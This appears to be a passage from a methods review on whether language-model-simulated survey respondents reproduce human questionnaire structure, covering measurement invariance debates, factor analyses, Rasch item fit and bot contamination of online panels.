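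Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories already exist. These models assume an unobserved tendency to agree and a set of thresholds that divide it into the five answers. The tendency has no upper limit, so a value of 5.6 is not a problem.

Welzel and colleagues also doubt that every questionnaire needs a latent variable. Bratt illustrates this with alcohol consumption. A survey can add up units of beer and wine even if people who drink more beer don't drink more wine, and a factor model is the wrong test for such a total. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values this way.

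The deeper disagreement is about what could replace the tests. Welzel and colleagues, like Kusano and colleagues, would check whether country averages relate to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues answer that this check already assumes comparable scores. If people in poorer countries agree more readily with any statement, a trust scale of positively worded items will correlate with poverty even if trust is the same everywhere, and a theory that predicts the correlation will appear to be confirmed. Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, simulated such shifts in data resembling those of Kusano and colleagues. The shifts generally weakened correlations across countries, but inflated them when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct and suppressed them when it ran the other way.

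Welzel and colleagues also argue that errors average out over thousands of respondents. The residuals in the factor model do, but a country whose intercept is 0.4 too high stays 0.4 too high however many people answer. Whether such shifts matter in practice depends on the data. Bratt used data from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries and found that simple country averages for social and political trust were practically indistinguishable from factor scores that allow for unequal loadings and intercepts. Bratt recommends simple averages for describing countries but warns that they can understate the uncertainty.

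Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whom Bratt counts among the strongest critics, reject the invariance requirement on statistical grounds. They argue that there is still an average difference between groups when its size varies from item to item, just as a drug has an average effect when it helps some patients more than others. The usual remedies also have drawbacks. Under partial invariance, for example, a comparison of Poland with Germany may rest on different items from a comparison of Poland with Austria. As Bratt quotes them, invariance testing "should not replace the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence". They still consider it useful for exploring data quality.

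Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that comparing raw averages can require strict invariance when the answers are ordered categories. In the ordinary factor model, the residual variance doesn't affect an item's average, but with ordered categories it does. Suppose respondents say yes whenever their tendency to agree is above 0, and the expected tendency is 1. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, 84 per cent say yes, but if the standard deviation is 0.5, 98 per cent do. Lowering a language model's temperature can shift the averages in a similar way, without any change in the construct.

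Critics of invariance testing have their strongest case when groups differ in ways a researcher wants to study. Kusano and colleagues trace the testing to the fair selection of individuals, where cultural influences on a score are a nuisance. In research on culture, those influences may be part of the subject. This argument does not apply to a simulated sample that stands in for a particular panel. If simulated Lithuanian employees use an item differently from real ones, the difference is an error in the simulation.

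### Are the tests too strict for today's models?

Bai and colleagues cite the human failures as a reason not to apply CFA and invariance tests to simulated respondents. To pass, they say, a simulation would have to resemble a human population more closely than human populations resemble one another. No current method comes close, so every simulation would fail, and the results would not show whether one method improved on another. They extend the objection to construct validity measures and propose using the way average Big Five personality scores vary with age instead, a trend they regard as stable across populations.

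Bai and colleagues gave a 120-item personality questionnaire to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, using 600 profiles in each condition. They summarised in a single number how far the simulated age curves were from human ones. With profiles that the model had written from census data, this distance was 70.25, and the simulated people were far too agreeable and conscientious. Instructing the model to answer honestly, without trying to look perfect, reduced the distance to 63.45. It was 51.21 with profiles written as short stories and 23.75 with profiles of fictional characters from the database Wikidata. The researchers conclude that more detailed and realistic profiles make the simulation more human.

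The distances do fall, but 23.75 is hard to judge because Bai and colleagues give no distance between two human samples. The total also does not show that the distance for extraversion rose, from 21.05 with the standard profiles to 30.80 with the stories. Fictional characters are not a sample of any population, so there is little reason to expect their personalities to vary with age as real people's do. They may come closest simply because novelists write fewer uniformly pleasant people than language models do.

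Age curves also depend on the property that Bai and colleagues want to set aside, because a researcher who compares the average conscientiousness of 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds has to assume that the items work in much the same way at both ages. Even a close match between age curves would not test the loadings or the correlations between traits.

Bai and colleagues are right that a "fail" is uninformative when every simulation fails, but a researcher can still record how far CFI falls, or how much each intercept differs from the human one, and see whether a new type of profile reduces the gap. The researcher can then compare that gap with the human ceiling by running the same test on two groups of people and reporting both results.

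Whether human groups pass depends partly on which groups are compared. Most of the human failures that Bai and colleagues cite are between countries or cultures, while men and women in the same student population passed every level on the employment support scale described earlier. Two random halves of one panel differ only by chance. For a simulation of Lithuanian employees, the fair upper standard is how closely a second sample of Lithuanian employees matches the first, and a sample from Latvia would set a useful lower standard. If the simulated answers are further from the Lithuanian ones than real Latvian answers are, the researcher would do better to use the Latvian data.

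Even if a simulated sample matches a real panel as well as human groups match each other, that does not make it a replacement for the panel. Human groups often fail invariance tests, but this does not justify substituting Dutch respondents for Lithuanian ones. A researcher who wants to replace the panel still needs the properties that the strict tests check, even if two countries rarely share them. For someone choosing between two versions of a profile, though, a trend may be enough.

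### The panel has errors of its own

Comparing simulated respondents with a real panel treats the panel as the standard, but the panel's answers contain several kinds of error. The simplest is sampling error. If two items correlate at .30 in the population, their correlation in a sample of 263 people will usually fall between .19 and .41. The correlations from two such samples will differ by more than .08 about a third of the time. Requiring a closer match from a simulated sample would mean requiring it to reproduce one panel's sampling error.

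Careless answering distorts the correlations between items. In an invented example, two items correlate at .50 among attentive respondents, with averages of 3 and variances of 1. If one respondent in ten picks answers from 1 to 5 at random, the correlation falls to .41. Random answers can also create correlations. If the two items are unrelated and attentive respondents instead average 4 on both, the careless respondents score lower on both items, with averages of 3, and the items correlate at .08 across the whole sample.

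Some people also tend to agree with whatever they read. If items load at .7, or −.7 when reverse-keyed, pairs of them correlate at .49 or −.49. If readiness to agree then varies between people and adds 0.10 to the variance of every item, two ordinary items correlate at .54, while an ordinary and a reverse-keyed item correlate at −.35. The one-factor model no longer fits the panel, and a simulated sample without this habit would fail the comparison because its data are cleaner. A simulation meant to forecast the panel's answers should include the habit, but one meant to test whether a new item measures engagement should not.

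### Answers written by AI

Online panels pay people to answer surveys, which attracts fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman found many apparent bots were people in other countries who knew little English and were answering for the money. Language models add another source of doubt. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood described in *PNAS* a program he had built that completes surveys by itself. He concludes in the abstract, reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

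How common such programs are is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between people who use a chatbot to help with some answers, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that maintain a panel account without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that when Westwood and a co-author later reported real contamination, they did not disclose enough of their method for others to check it. *PNAS* rejected the reply. One of its five authors works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

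The best available figures also come from Prolific. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, and about 16 per cent of 400 from a thirteenth platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific's detector had made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. With so few human cases, its true rate of false alarms could still be around 2 per cent, so the figure of under 1 per cent is compatible with no contamination. That figure may also be too low for panels in general, because the study used participants with high approval ratings. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the detector.

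The flagged responses were mostly inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests old-fashioned scripted bots. When the researchers had three chatbots take the survey, they scored better than people on nearly all measures of quality. Contamination by chatbots therefore affects a comparison with a simulated sample differently than contamination by scripted bots does.

Scripted bots act like careless respondents. They usually weaken the correlations within a scale in the human data, so a simulated sample looks more over-coherent than it is. Bots in two panels can also lower the agreement between the panels, which lowers the human ceiling that the simulation has to reach.

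Chatbot answers make a human panel look more like a simulated sample. If a share c of the panel's answers comes from a model that answers like the simulated sample, any difference between the panel's average and the simulation's shrinks to 1 − c of its true size. At 16 per cent, a gap of 0.50 becomes 0.42; at 1 per cent, the change is negligible. Correlations can change more. Abdurahman and colleagues found that without varied profiles, a model gives nearly the same answers every time. Suppose such answers make up 16 per cent of a panel and are all one point above the human average on every favourable item. Two items that are unrelated among people, each with a variance of 1, would then correlate at .14 in the panel. The panel would show some of the good-to-bad dimension that distinguishes simulated data from human data, so a simulated sample with the same fault would look more human than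 it is.

Contamination also affects open-ended answers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) examines participants' use of language models and the homogenisation that comes with it. Researchers can avoid the problem by using panel data from before chatbots were widely available, but results from those older surveys may be in a model's training data.

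## Does a simulated sample show the same factor structure as a human one?

Early simulated samples' answers to long personality questionnaires did not even form the same factors as people's. Later samples have done better on short scales. In two cases the researchers accepted scalar invariance, a level many comparisons between countries do not reach.

### The first tests

The first studies used questionnaires on the Big Five, the personality traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item version to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, a model from Meta, without any profile. To see how far a model agrees with everything, the researchers flipped its answers to reverse-keyed items such as "I am introverted", turning a 5 into a 1, and calculated:

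agree bias = average of ordinary items − average of flipped reverse-keyed items

The average bias was close to 0 among about a million people who had taken the questionnaire online, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A model has a bias of 1.5 if, for example, its unflipped answers average 3.75 on both ordinary and reverse-keyed items, meaning that it mildly agrees with being both extraverted and introverted. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89 per cent of people, so it was unusual but still within the human range.

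Sühr and colleagues then tested the factor structure with a 60-item questionnaire, the BFI-2, and 100 profiles built from short statements such as "I love to hike". In human data, the items sort into five blocks, one for each trait. No model produced these blocks, whether it answered the items separately or in one conversation. In a confirmatory factor analysis of all five traits, the best CFI was .58 for GPT-4 and .36 for the other two models. The CFI for human data was only .71, on the 50-item questionnaire, so the five-factor model does not fit human answers well either.

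GPT-4 looked better when the researchers analysed one trait at a time. Its average CFI was .78, almost the same as the human .79. When they split each trait into three facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, the human CFI rose to .90 but GPT-4's fell to .55. That fall is odd because three factors that are free to correlate can reproduce any pattern of correlations that a single factor can, so they should fit at least as well. The analysis may have kept the facets uncorrelated, in which case the .55 is not comparable with the human figure.

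The study also found high reliability without the right structure. When Llama 2 received all items in one conversation, its alpha averaged .94, compared with .87 for people, but its average CFI for a single trait was only .49.

Because of the poor fit, Sühr and colleagues did not run the multigroup tests, so their conclusion that the questionnaire is not invariant rests on the configural level. The test was also hard to pass. With only 100 respondents and 60 items, chi-square tends to be too high, which lowers CFI. A profile about hiking also contains little that would make one simulated respondent consistently more neurotic than another.

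In their later position paper, Sühr and colleagues use the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" to illustrate the problem. Its loading on openness was .60 in a human sample and .25 for GPT-4, so openness accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in people's answers and 6 per cent in GPT-4's. GPT-4's answers came from 100 repetitions of the same questionnaire, without profiles. It gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, which the researchers had to leave out. A low loading is unsurprising when the repetitions differ so little, although the researchers report that profiles did not produce invariance either.

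The content of the profile does make a difference. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) compared generic profiles with demographic ones. The generic profiles were four or five random sentences about a fictional person. The demographic profiles listed the age, sex, ethnicity, education, occupation, income and family situation of real people from a BBC personality survey. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 104 items on the Big Five, mood, aggression and creativity for 150 generic and 1,000 demographic profiles, with a separate prompt for each item and a temperature of 0.

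With generic profiles, all of GPT-4's alphas were at least .70, the usual minimum. Its loadings on the Big Five items were similar to people's except for neuroticism, where all but one were below .40. With demographic profiles, only four of 13 subscales reached .70 for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5. The software could not estimate the five-factor model for GPT-4's answers, probably because the factors were too strongly correlated. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the generic profiles did better because they refer more directly to how a person thinks, feels and behaves, whereas demographic facts are only weakly linked to personality.

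GPT-3.5's answers to the demographic profiles had an RMSEA of .06, the same as people's, although most loadings were below .50. RMSEA can mislead here because when items hardly correlate, even a wrong factor model predicts correlations close to the observed ones. If a factor model is off by a fifth on every correlation, its error is .10 when the items correlate at .49 but only .02 when they correlate at .09. An index similar to CFI did show the problem, at .57 for GPT-3.5 and .75 for people.

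Petrov and colleagues also compared the simulated trait scores with those of the people the demographic profiles described. The average difference was .63 points for GPT-3.5 and .62 for GPT-4 on a five-point scale. If people's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7, guessing the average score for everyone would be off by .56 points on average, so the models may have done no better than a constant guess. The errors were larger for people who were less agreeable, less conscientious or more neurotic.

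### Four preregistered comparisons

Cipriani and colleagues tested all four levels of invariance in four studies and preregistered their hypotheses and methods. Each study compared about 300 people in the United Kingdom with about 300 simulated respondents from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each simulated respondent's profile gave an age, a gender and, except in Study 2, an ethnicity. Each prompt contained the whole questionnaire, and each simulated answer is the average over three such prompts.

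Studies 1 and 2 used existing scales. The Study 1 scale, which the same research group had developed, has 15 items on noticing climate change, for instance in the temperature, in the media or in one's own feelings. The Study 2 scale has 25 items on how competent people feel with information technology. For Studies 3 and 4, the researchers developed new scales from simulated answers before surveying people. These scales cover shame and guilt about using AI (9 items) and anxiety about AI (13 items).

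The table gives the CFI at each level, with the change from the previous level in brackets:

| Level | Study 1: climate change | Study 2: information technology | Study 3: shame and guilt | Study 4: AI anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | .894 | .953 | .980 | .962 |
| Metric | .853 (−.041) | .937 (−.016) | .972 (−.008) | .956 (−.006) |
| Scalar | .762 (−.091) | .906 (−.031) | .961 (−.011) | .949 (−.007) |
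| Strict | .000 (−.762) | .819 (−.087) | .000 (−.961) | .390 (−.559) |
| Highest level the researchers accepted | None | Configural, with "partial" metric support | Scalar | Scalar |

By Chen's limits, which Cipriani and colleagues adopted, Study 2 fails at the metric level because only the change in RMSEA is small enough. Study 3 narrowly fails at the scalar level, where CFI falls by .011 against a limit of .010, although Cipriani and colleagues count it as a pass. Only Study 4 reaches scalar invariance within these limits. Cipriani and colleagues report "consistent configural and metric invariance" in their abstract, but Study 1 had neither and Study 2 failed at the metric level. No study would pass the metric level under the stricter limit of .002 that Meade and colleagues proposed.

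In Yang and Ma's analysis of trust in scientists, requiring equal intercepts across 68 countries lowered CFI by .029. CFI fell about as much in Study 2 and less than half as much in Studies 3 and 4. But the questionnaires differ, and testing two groups is not the same as testing 68. The 68 countries had also passed the test of metric invariance, which Study 2 did not.

In Study 1, the four-factor model fitted the simulated answers badly even on their own, with a CFI of .827. But the simulated answers account for only about 355 of the 659 points of chi-square in the configural model, and the human answers account for the other 304 or so. (The split is approximate because the software corrects chi-square for non-normal data.) With 84 degrees of freedom and 316 people, a chi-square of 304 gives an RMSEA of about .09, so the model fitted the human answers loosely too. The failure in Study 1 was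 therefore partly a problem with the scale.

Cipriani and colleagues offer other explanations for this result. The scale has five answer options, while the other studies had six or seven. Climate change is politicised, and disinformation about it may have affected the training data. They also mention a difference in the factor-analytic method behind the original scale. Since the four studies differ in all these respects and several more, we cannot tell from their results which of the differences matters.

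In Study 2, the simulated answers on their own had an acceptable CFI of .945, but their RMSEA of .091 was above the researchers' limit of .080, even though the correlations implied by the model typically differed from the observed ones by only .02. The RMSEA was probably high because the items correlated very strongly, which leaves little residual variance, so small discrepancies have a large effect on RMSEA. This is the reverse of what happened with GPT-3.5 in Petrov and colleagues' study. Averaging over prompts raises the correlations further. In the earlier example of ten items sent separately, averaging three random draws for every item would raise the correlation between two items from .28 to .54.

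Averaging also changes the residual variance, so the failure of strict invariance in all four studies is weak evidence against the simulation. Cipriani and colleagues describe the residual variability in Study 4 as higher in the simulated data, which is surprising because averaging should have lowered it. In Studies 1 and 3 the strict model did not yield an admissible solution, so the CFI of .000 does not measure how different the two samples were.

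### Scales built from simulated answers

The two studies with the best results are also the only two that used simulated data to choose the scale's items. In both, the researchers wrote draft items, had experts rate them and gave the surviving items to GPT-4o-mini to answer. They then ran exploratory factor analyses, which look for factors without fixing them in advance, and kept the items that formed clear factors in the simulated answers. The invariance tests later compared people with this same simulated sample, which was bound to fit well because the researchers had chosen the items to suit it.

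The factor model was not guaranteed to fit people, whom the researchers surveyed in February and March 2025. In the human data, the CFI was .963 and the RMSEA .080 in Study 3, and .943 and .088 in Study 4. GPT-4o-mini's training data end in October 2023, so it could not have reproduced these people's answers from memory. These results are good evidence that a simulated pilot can lead to a usable set of factors.

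This result doesn't show how much the simulation contributed, because experts had already vetted the items, and items about privacy will probably correlate more with one another than with items about job loss, whoever selects them. A useful control would have been a second scale built from the same pool without simulated data, for example by picking items at random within each topic. The scales are also short. In Study 4, five factors share 13 items, so at least two of them have no more than two items each, which leaves few loadings for the invariance test to compare.

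Cipriani and colleagues suggest that a language model interprets items by a "common semantic denominator" and that factors found in its answers may therefore generalise better than factors from one human sample. Selection could produce the same result. Items that fall into clear groups in simulated data are probably those with the least ambiguous wording, and people may find them easier to answer consistently as well. (Whether wording alone can produce a factor structure is a question for a later section.)

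### Similar factors, different people

Differences in typical scores did not follow the same pattern as the factor structure. In Study 1, where the factor structure did not hold, people and simulated respondents did not differ significantly in their typical score on any subscale. They did differ significantly on shame and guilt in Study 3, and on four of the five subscales in Study 4. Scalar invariance allows such differences, but a researcher who checked only averages would have judged Study 1 the best of the four simulations. The variances and the shapes of the distributions differed significantly on every subscale in every study.

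Individuals can be compared directly only in Study 2, because each simulated respondent had the age and gender of a particular person. The intraclass correlation between the simulated and human scores was .19, where 1 means the two scores in every pair are identical and a value near 0 means pairs agree no better than chance. This correlation is low, but unsurprising for profiles with so little information.

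In Study 2, the simulated subscales correlated almost as strongly with other human subscales as with their own human counterparts. Across the six simulated and six real scores, matching pairs correlated at .27 on average and the other pairs at .26. Simulated scores for communicating online, for example, correlated .30 with people's scores for communicating and .35 with their scores for solving technical problems. Matching pairs should correlate more strongly if the subscales carry separate information, so there is no discriminant evidence in Campbell and Fiske's terms. The simulated scores seem to contain one piece of information about each person, roughly how confident someone of that age and gender is with technology. Yet the six-factor model fitted the simulated answers with a CFI of .945. Those factors must mostly reflect how the language model answers the items, because they do not correspond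 to differences between these people.

The other three studies had no exact pairs, so the researchers repeatedly matched simulated respondents with people of the same age bracket, gender and ethnicity. They found correlations from −.01 to .06. Two real people matched this way might not agree any better, so these correlations are at most weak evidence against the simulation.

### Learning, motivation, personality and trust

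Studies of other questionnaires are hard to compare, because some had no human sample and others never ran a confirmatory test. Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) ran one of the more detailed studies, *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Large for answers from 1,000 simulated students each to a 44-item questionnaire on motivation and learning strategies. The models invented the students' profiles. After data cleaning, 606 to 984 students per model remained.

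Human studies of this questionnaire mostly support either four or five factors, so Vogelsmeier and colleagues tested both versions. Neither fitted any model's answers, with CFIs between .71 and .83. In exploratory analyses, the answers from Claude and Gemini came closest to the theoretical structure. Their answers to most reverse-worded items ran in the right direction, whereas in the other three models' data these items did not load on the intended factors. But in both Claude's and Gemini's data, items about interest in the subject, study techniques and self-regulation formed one large factor. In Claude's data, items about memorising facts also grouped with those about test anxiety, perhaps because both concern exams.

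Vogelsmeier and colleagues consider Gemini the most promising of the five, partly because its answers varied more, but its scales were also the least distinct. On average, the other four scales explained 92 per cent of the variance in each one. The researchers think this is higher than real data would produce, though they had no human sample of their own to compare it with. In their trials, the models' answers also often drifted from the intended direction towards the end of the questionnaire, which would blur the factors of a long scale more than those of a short one.

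In *Exploring the Psychometric Validity of AI-Generated Student Responses* (Wang, 2025), GPT-4o answered the Academic Motivation Scale for 2,000 virtual students. Exploratory and confirmatory factor analyses reproduced the scale's intended structure, and the students fell into distinct motivational groups. GPT-4o did poorly on learning strategies, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the different results.

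Results can also differ sharply between scales of one questionnaire. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* (2025), Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues had GPT-4o play 826 Spanish students and answer a short version of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire in six languages. The short version has 24 yes-or-no items, six for each of four scales. The paper reports averages and alphas, which do not test factor structure. Alpha was between .94 and .98 for extraversion, but between .10 and .58 for psychoticism, a scale of impulsiveness and disregard for rules. For the lie scale, which detects people who present themselves too favourably, alpha was below .50 in every language except English.

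A high alpha can reflect scores bunched at the two ends of a scale, as with the Spanish extraversion scores, where alpha was .97. The simulated students averaged 2.21 on a scale from 0 to 6, with a standard deviation of 2.67. The highest possible standard deviation for that average is 2.89, which would require every student to score either 0 or 6, so the simulated students were close to that extreme. Real students averaged 4.56, with a standard deviation of 1.83. On the lie scale, the simulated students' scores varied too little. Spanish scores this scale in the opposite direction, but in the other five languages the average was at least 5.8 out of 6. Nearly all the simulated students claimed nearly every virtue, which left almost no variation for the items to share.

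De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to try out eight items on trust in AI before surveying 1,000 Americans. GPT-4 completed 800 questionnaires, five for each of 160 prompts. Parallel analysis, a method of choosing the number of factors, suggested three for the simulated data and two for the answers from people who had used a language model. Another method suggested two for the simulated data.

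This apparent near match is weak evidence of a shared structure, because each profile already stated how much the person trusts language models. One described a 22-year-old woman who does not trust them at all. Such a line will push the answers to all eight items up or down together, so high correlations between them were almost inevitable. The human structure is also an uncertain standard, because its two factors correlated at .94 in the final six-item version and are hard to tell apart from a single factor.

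### What separates the passes from the failures?

Using a better model helps to a limited extent. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in both of the early studies, but GPT-4o-mini had both its best and worst results within one research project. All the models in these factor studies date from early 2025 or before, so current models may do better on the questionnaires the older ones failed.

The content of the profile seems to matter more when each item has its own prompt. Petrov and colleagues' demographic profiles gave the models little information, and the items did not group clearly into the expected traits. Cipriani and colleagues used even thinner profiles and still found clear factors, but their model received all the items at once. Those factors may therefore come from the model's own earlier answers and have little to do with the person described.

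Short scales also have an advantage. The clearest failures involve questionnaires with 44 and 60 items, including reverse-keyed items that several models handled badly. The two scales for which Cipriani and colleagues accepted scalar invariance have 9 and 13 items. But short scales can fail too. Simulated answers to the 15-item climate scale did not fit its factors well, although people's answers didn't either.

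The answer also depends on the criterion for a matching factor structure. De Duro and colleagues compared the number of factors, which two samples can share even if different items belong to them. Similar loadings are stronger evidence, but some similarity arises by chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured it with Tucker's congruence, an index that is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. For work engagement, the average over 37 models was .86, compared with their chance baseline of .76. Congruence was lower for work performance, but they conclude that the models did preserve the factor structure there.

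In Cipriani and colleagues' studies, results differed most between existing scales and scales built from simulated answers, and most researchers would want to simulate answers to existing scales. To test whether item selection explains this gap, researchers could use human answers alone to build a scale from the expert-approved items in Study 3, then give it to a new simulated sample. If the human and simulated answers to this scale also came close to scalar invariance, item selection could not be the main reason for the good result with the scale built from simulated answers. If the result were closer to that of Study 2, simulated samples might still be useful for drafting scales, but good results on those scales would overstate how well simulated samples can replace people on other scales.

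## Do individual questions and answer categories work the same way for a model?

A simulated sample can reproduce a questionnaire's factors even if one item works quite differently than it does in people, or if simulated respondents almost never choose one of the answers. To find such faults, researchers need a prediction for every item and every answer, which the Rasch model provides.

### People, items and answers on one scale

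The simplest version covers questions with right and wrong answers. Each person has a standing θ, such as their ability in algebra, and each item has a difficulty δ. The probability of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

p = exp(θ − δ) / [1 + exp(θ − δ)]

The unit of this scale is the logit. Someone whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right. One more logit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, and two more to 88 per cent. Items have no separate loadings in this model, so an extra logit multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, about 2.7, on every item.

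The rating scale model extends this to questionnaires by treating the answers as a series of steps. Four possible answers give three steps. Each step's location is the item's difficulty plus a threshold for that step, which is the same for all items. A person whose standing equals a step's location is equally likely to choose the answer just below the step and the one just above it.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, fitted this model to a national survey of 6,245 South Korean adults. Respondents rated how well they could do tasks without help, on seven items about computers and seven about mobile devices, by choosing "not at all", "not really", "somewhat" or "very much". For the computer items, the thresholds were −3.59, 0.04 and 3.55. Scanning for malware was the hardest task, with a difficulty of 1.03. Adding this to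 the thresholds puts its steps at −2.56, 1.07 and 4.58. Sending files was the easiest, at −0.83, with steps at −4.42, −0.79 and 2.72. The average adult's standing was 0.31, which under the model means a 65 per cent chance of answering "not really" about malware and a 70 per cent chance of answering "somewhat" about sending files.

### Human answers as the yardstick

Song and Hong estimated these item values from people's answers and held them fixed when they scored simulated respondents. A simulated respondent's standing is the point on the human scale that best matches its total score. The item values predict how a person at that point would answer each item, and the researcher can check whether the simulated answers agree. The standing does not imply that a language model has digital skills, or that the items measure the same construct in both samples.

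The usual check is a statistic called infit. For each item, it compares how far the answers are from the model's expectations with how far they should be:

infit = sum of (answer − expected answer)² / sum of the variances the model predicts

An infit of 1 means that answers vary as much as the measurement model predicts. If the answers are numbered from 1 to 4, a person at 0.31 has an expected answer of 2.28 on the malware item, with a variance of 0.28 because some people at that level answer "somewhat". If every simulated respondent at 0.31 answered "not really" (2), the squared deviation would be only 0.08 and infit would be about 0.27. By convention, an infit below 0.70 means that answers are too predictable. Test developers rarely delete an item for this reason, but in a simulated sample a low infit shows that the answers vary less than people's do.

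### Digital skills in South Korea

For the simulated sample, Song and Hong drew 1,300 profiles from a public collection of invented Koreans. The profiles matched the population's combination of age, education, region and sex, and each included short texts about the person's work, family and interests. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, at a temperature of 1. They gave it one profile and one item at a time, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

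| | Computer: people | Computer: simulated | Mobile: people | Mobile: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | .965 | .944 | .938 | .937 |
| "Not at all", share of answers | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| "Not at all" to all seven items, share of respondents | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Average standing (logits) | 0.31 | 2.72 | 1.21 | 2.07 |
| Standard deviation of standing | 3.97 | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.12 |
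| Items with infit below 0.70 | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

The simulated sample has almost no one with very low skills, and its average on the computer items is 2.4 logits too high. The gap is clearest among people aged 60 and over with at most primary education. In this group, 86 per cent of real people answered "not at all" to all seven computer items, and no simulated respondent did. The average total, on a scale from 7 to 28, was 7.5 for real people and 14.6 for simulated respondents. A stereotype that had everyone in this group answering "not at all" to every item would have been more accurate than the model's answers.

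Alpha did not reveal the problem. A sample with a narrower range of skill normally has a lower alpha, because skill accounts for less of the variance in total scores. When Song and Hong generated artificial answers from the human Rasch model with the simulated sample's average and spread, alpha fell by about .055. In the language model's answers, it fell by only .021 on the computer items and .001 on the mobile items, because the random scatter had shrunk along with the range of skill.

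Twelve of the 14 items had an infit between 0.45 and 0.68. The simulated sample's higher average skill cannot explain this, because artificial answers generated from the human model at the same standings produced no infit below 0.70. The computer items also had no infit below 0.70 among 517 real people aged 19 to 39 with upper secondary education, a group that gave few low answers. When Song and Hong had the language model answer three times for 200 of the profiles, the variance in standing between repetitions was a little over a third of what the human model implies.

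The two exceptions were the malware items, with infits of 1.46 and 1.78. When Song and Hong re-estimated the difficulties from the simulated answers, scanning for malware was about 1.8 logits harder, relative to the other tasks, than it was for people. At the same standing, a simulated respondent's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring answers were therefore about a sixth of a person's. A difference like this is called differential item functioning. (It can also occur between groups within a simulated sample, as with the gender differences in *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, which did not follow the human pattern.)

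### What a developer would have done

Song and Hong then treated the simulated answers as if they came from a pilot study. Only 16 of the 9,100 answers to the computer items were "not at all", and the estimates for a four-answer scale did not converge. The standard remedy is to merge the rare answer with its neighbour, in this case "not really". After the merge, the estimates converged and no item had an infit of 1.30 or more, the usual sign of erratic answers. A developer with only these data would probably have kept the three-answer scale.

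The same merger in the human data nearly doubled the share of people with the lowest possible computer score, from 13.7 to 25.8 per cent. The questionnaire could not have distinguished degrees of low skill among these people. On the computer items, person separation, the ratio of the spread in people's skill levels to the measurement error, fell from 3.31 to 2.26, and reliability fell from .92 to .84. The loss was smaller on the mobile items, where separation fell from 2.59 to 2.22.

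The simulated pilot would also have misled the developer about which items to add. Most simulated respondents were well above the difficulty of the computer items, which suggests adding harder ones. The human data show that the developer also needs easier ones, or an opening question that identifies people who never use a computer.

The two samples agreed on one decision. When the researchers estimated item values separately for each sample, neither had an item with an infit of 1.30 or more. But this agreement is partly an artefact of the separate estimates. In the simulated sample's own analysis, scanning for malware was 5.6 logits harder than the average computer task and 8.7 logits harder than the average mobile one. Estimating the values separately had stretched the scale to fit the predictable answers, so their predictability showed up as low infit only when the item values were fixed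 at the human estimates.

### Attempts to bring back the low answers

After seeing these results, Song and Hong preregistered three changes that might restore the missing low answers. They would count a change as successful if "not at all" appeared at least half as often in the simulated answers as in people's answers.

The original prompt told the model not to rely on stereotypes about demographic groups. When that instruction was removed for 400 profiles, "not at all" still made up only 0.2 per cent of computer answers and 0.3 per cent of mobile answers. When the answers were shown in reverse order for 250 profiles, the shares were still only 0.4 and 0.3 per cent.

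The third change added information about digital life to the 400 profiles. This information came from real survey participants of the same age group, education, region and sex, and covered the devices in their homes, whether they had used the internet in the past month, how often they used a smart device and what for. The share of "not at all" answers rose to 1.3 per cent on both sets of items, still less than a tenth of the human rate. None of the changes produced a respondent who answered "not at all" to every item.

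An exploratory analysis suggests that missing information is only part of the reason. Twenty-five of the expanded profiles said the person had not used the internet in the past month. For these profiles, the model answered "not at all" to 17 per cent of the computer items and "not really" to 75 per cent. The 374 real people who reported the same answered "not at all" 78 per cent of the time. The groups are small and not otherwise matched, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The model seems to avoid the bottom of the scale even when the profile gives good reason to choose it.

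The study used one Korean questionnaire and one model, which did little reasoning before each answer. A newer model might choose the lowest answer more often. Song and Hong also did not test whether the items work alike across human groups, so we don't know how much of the malware difference would appear between, for example, younger and older Koreans.

### What a factor analysis can miss

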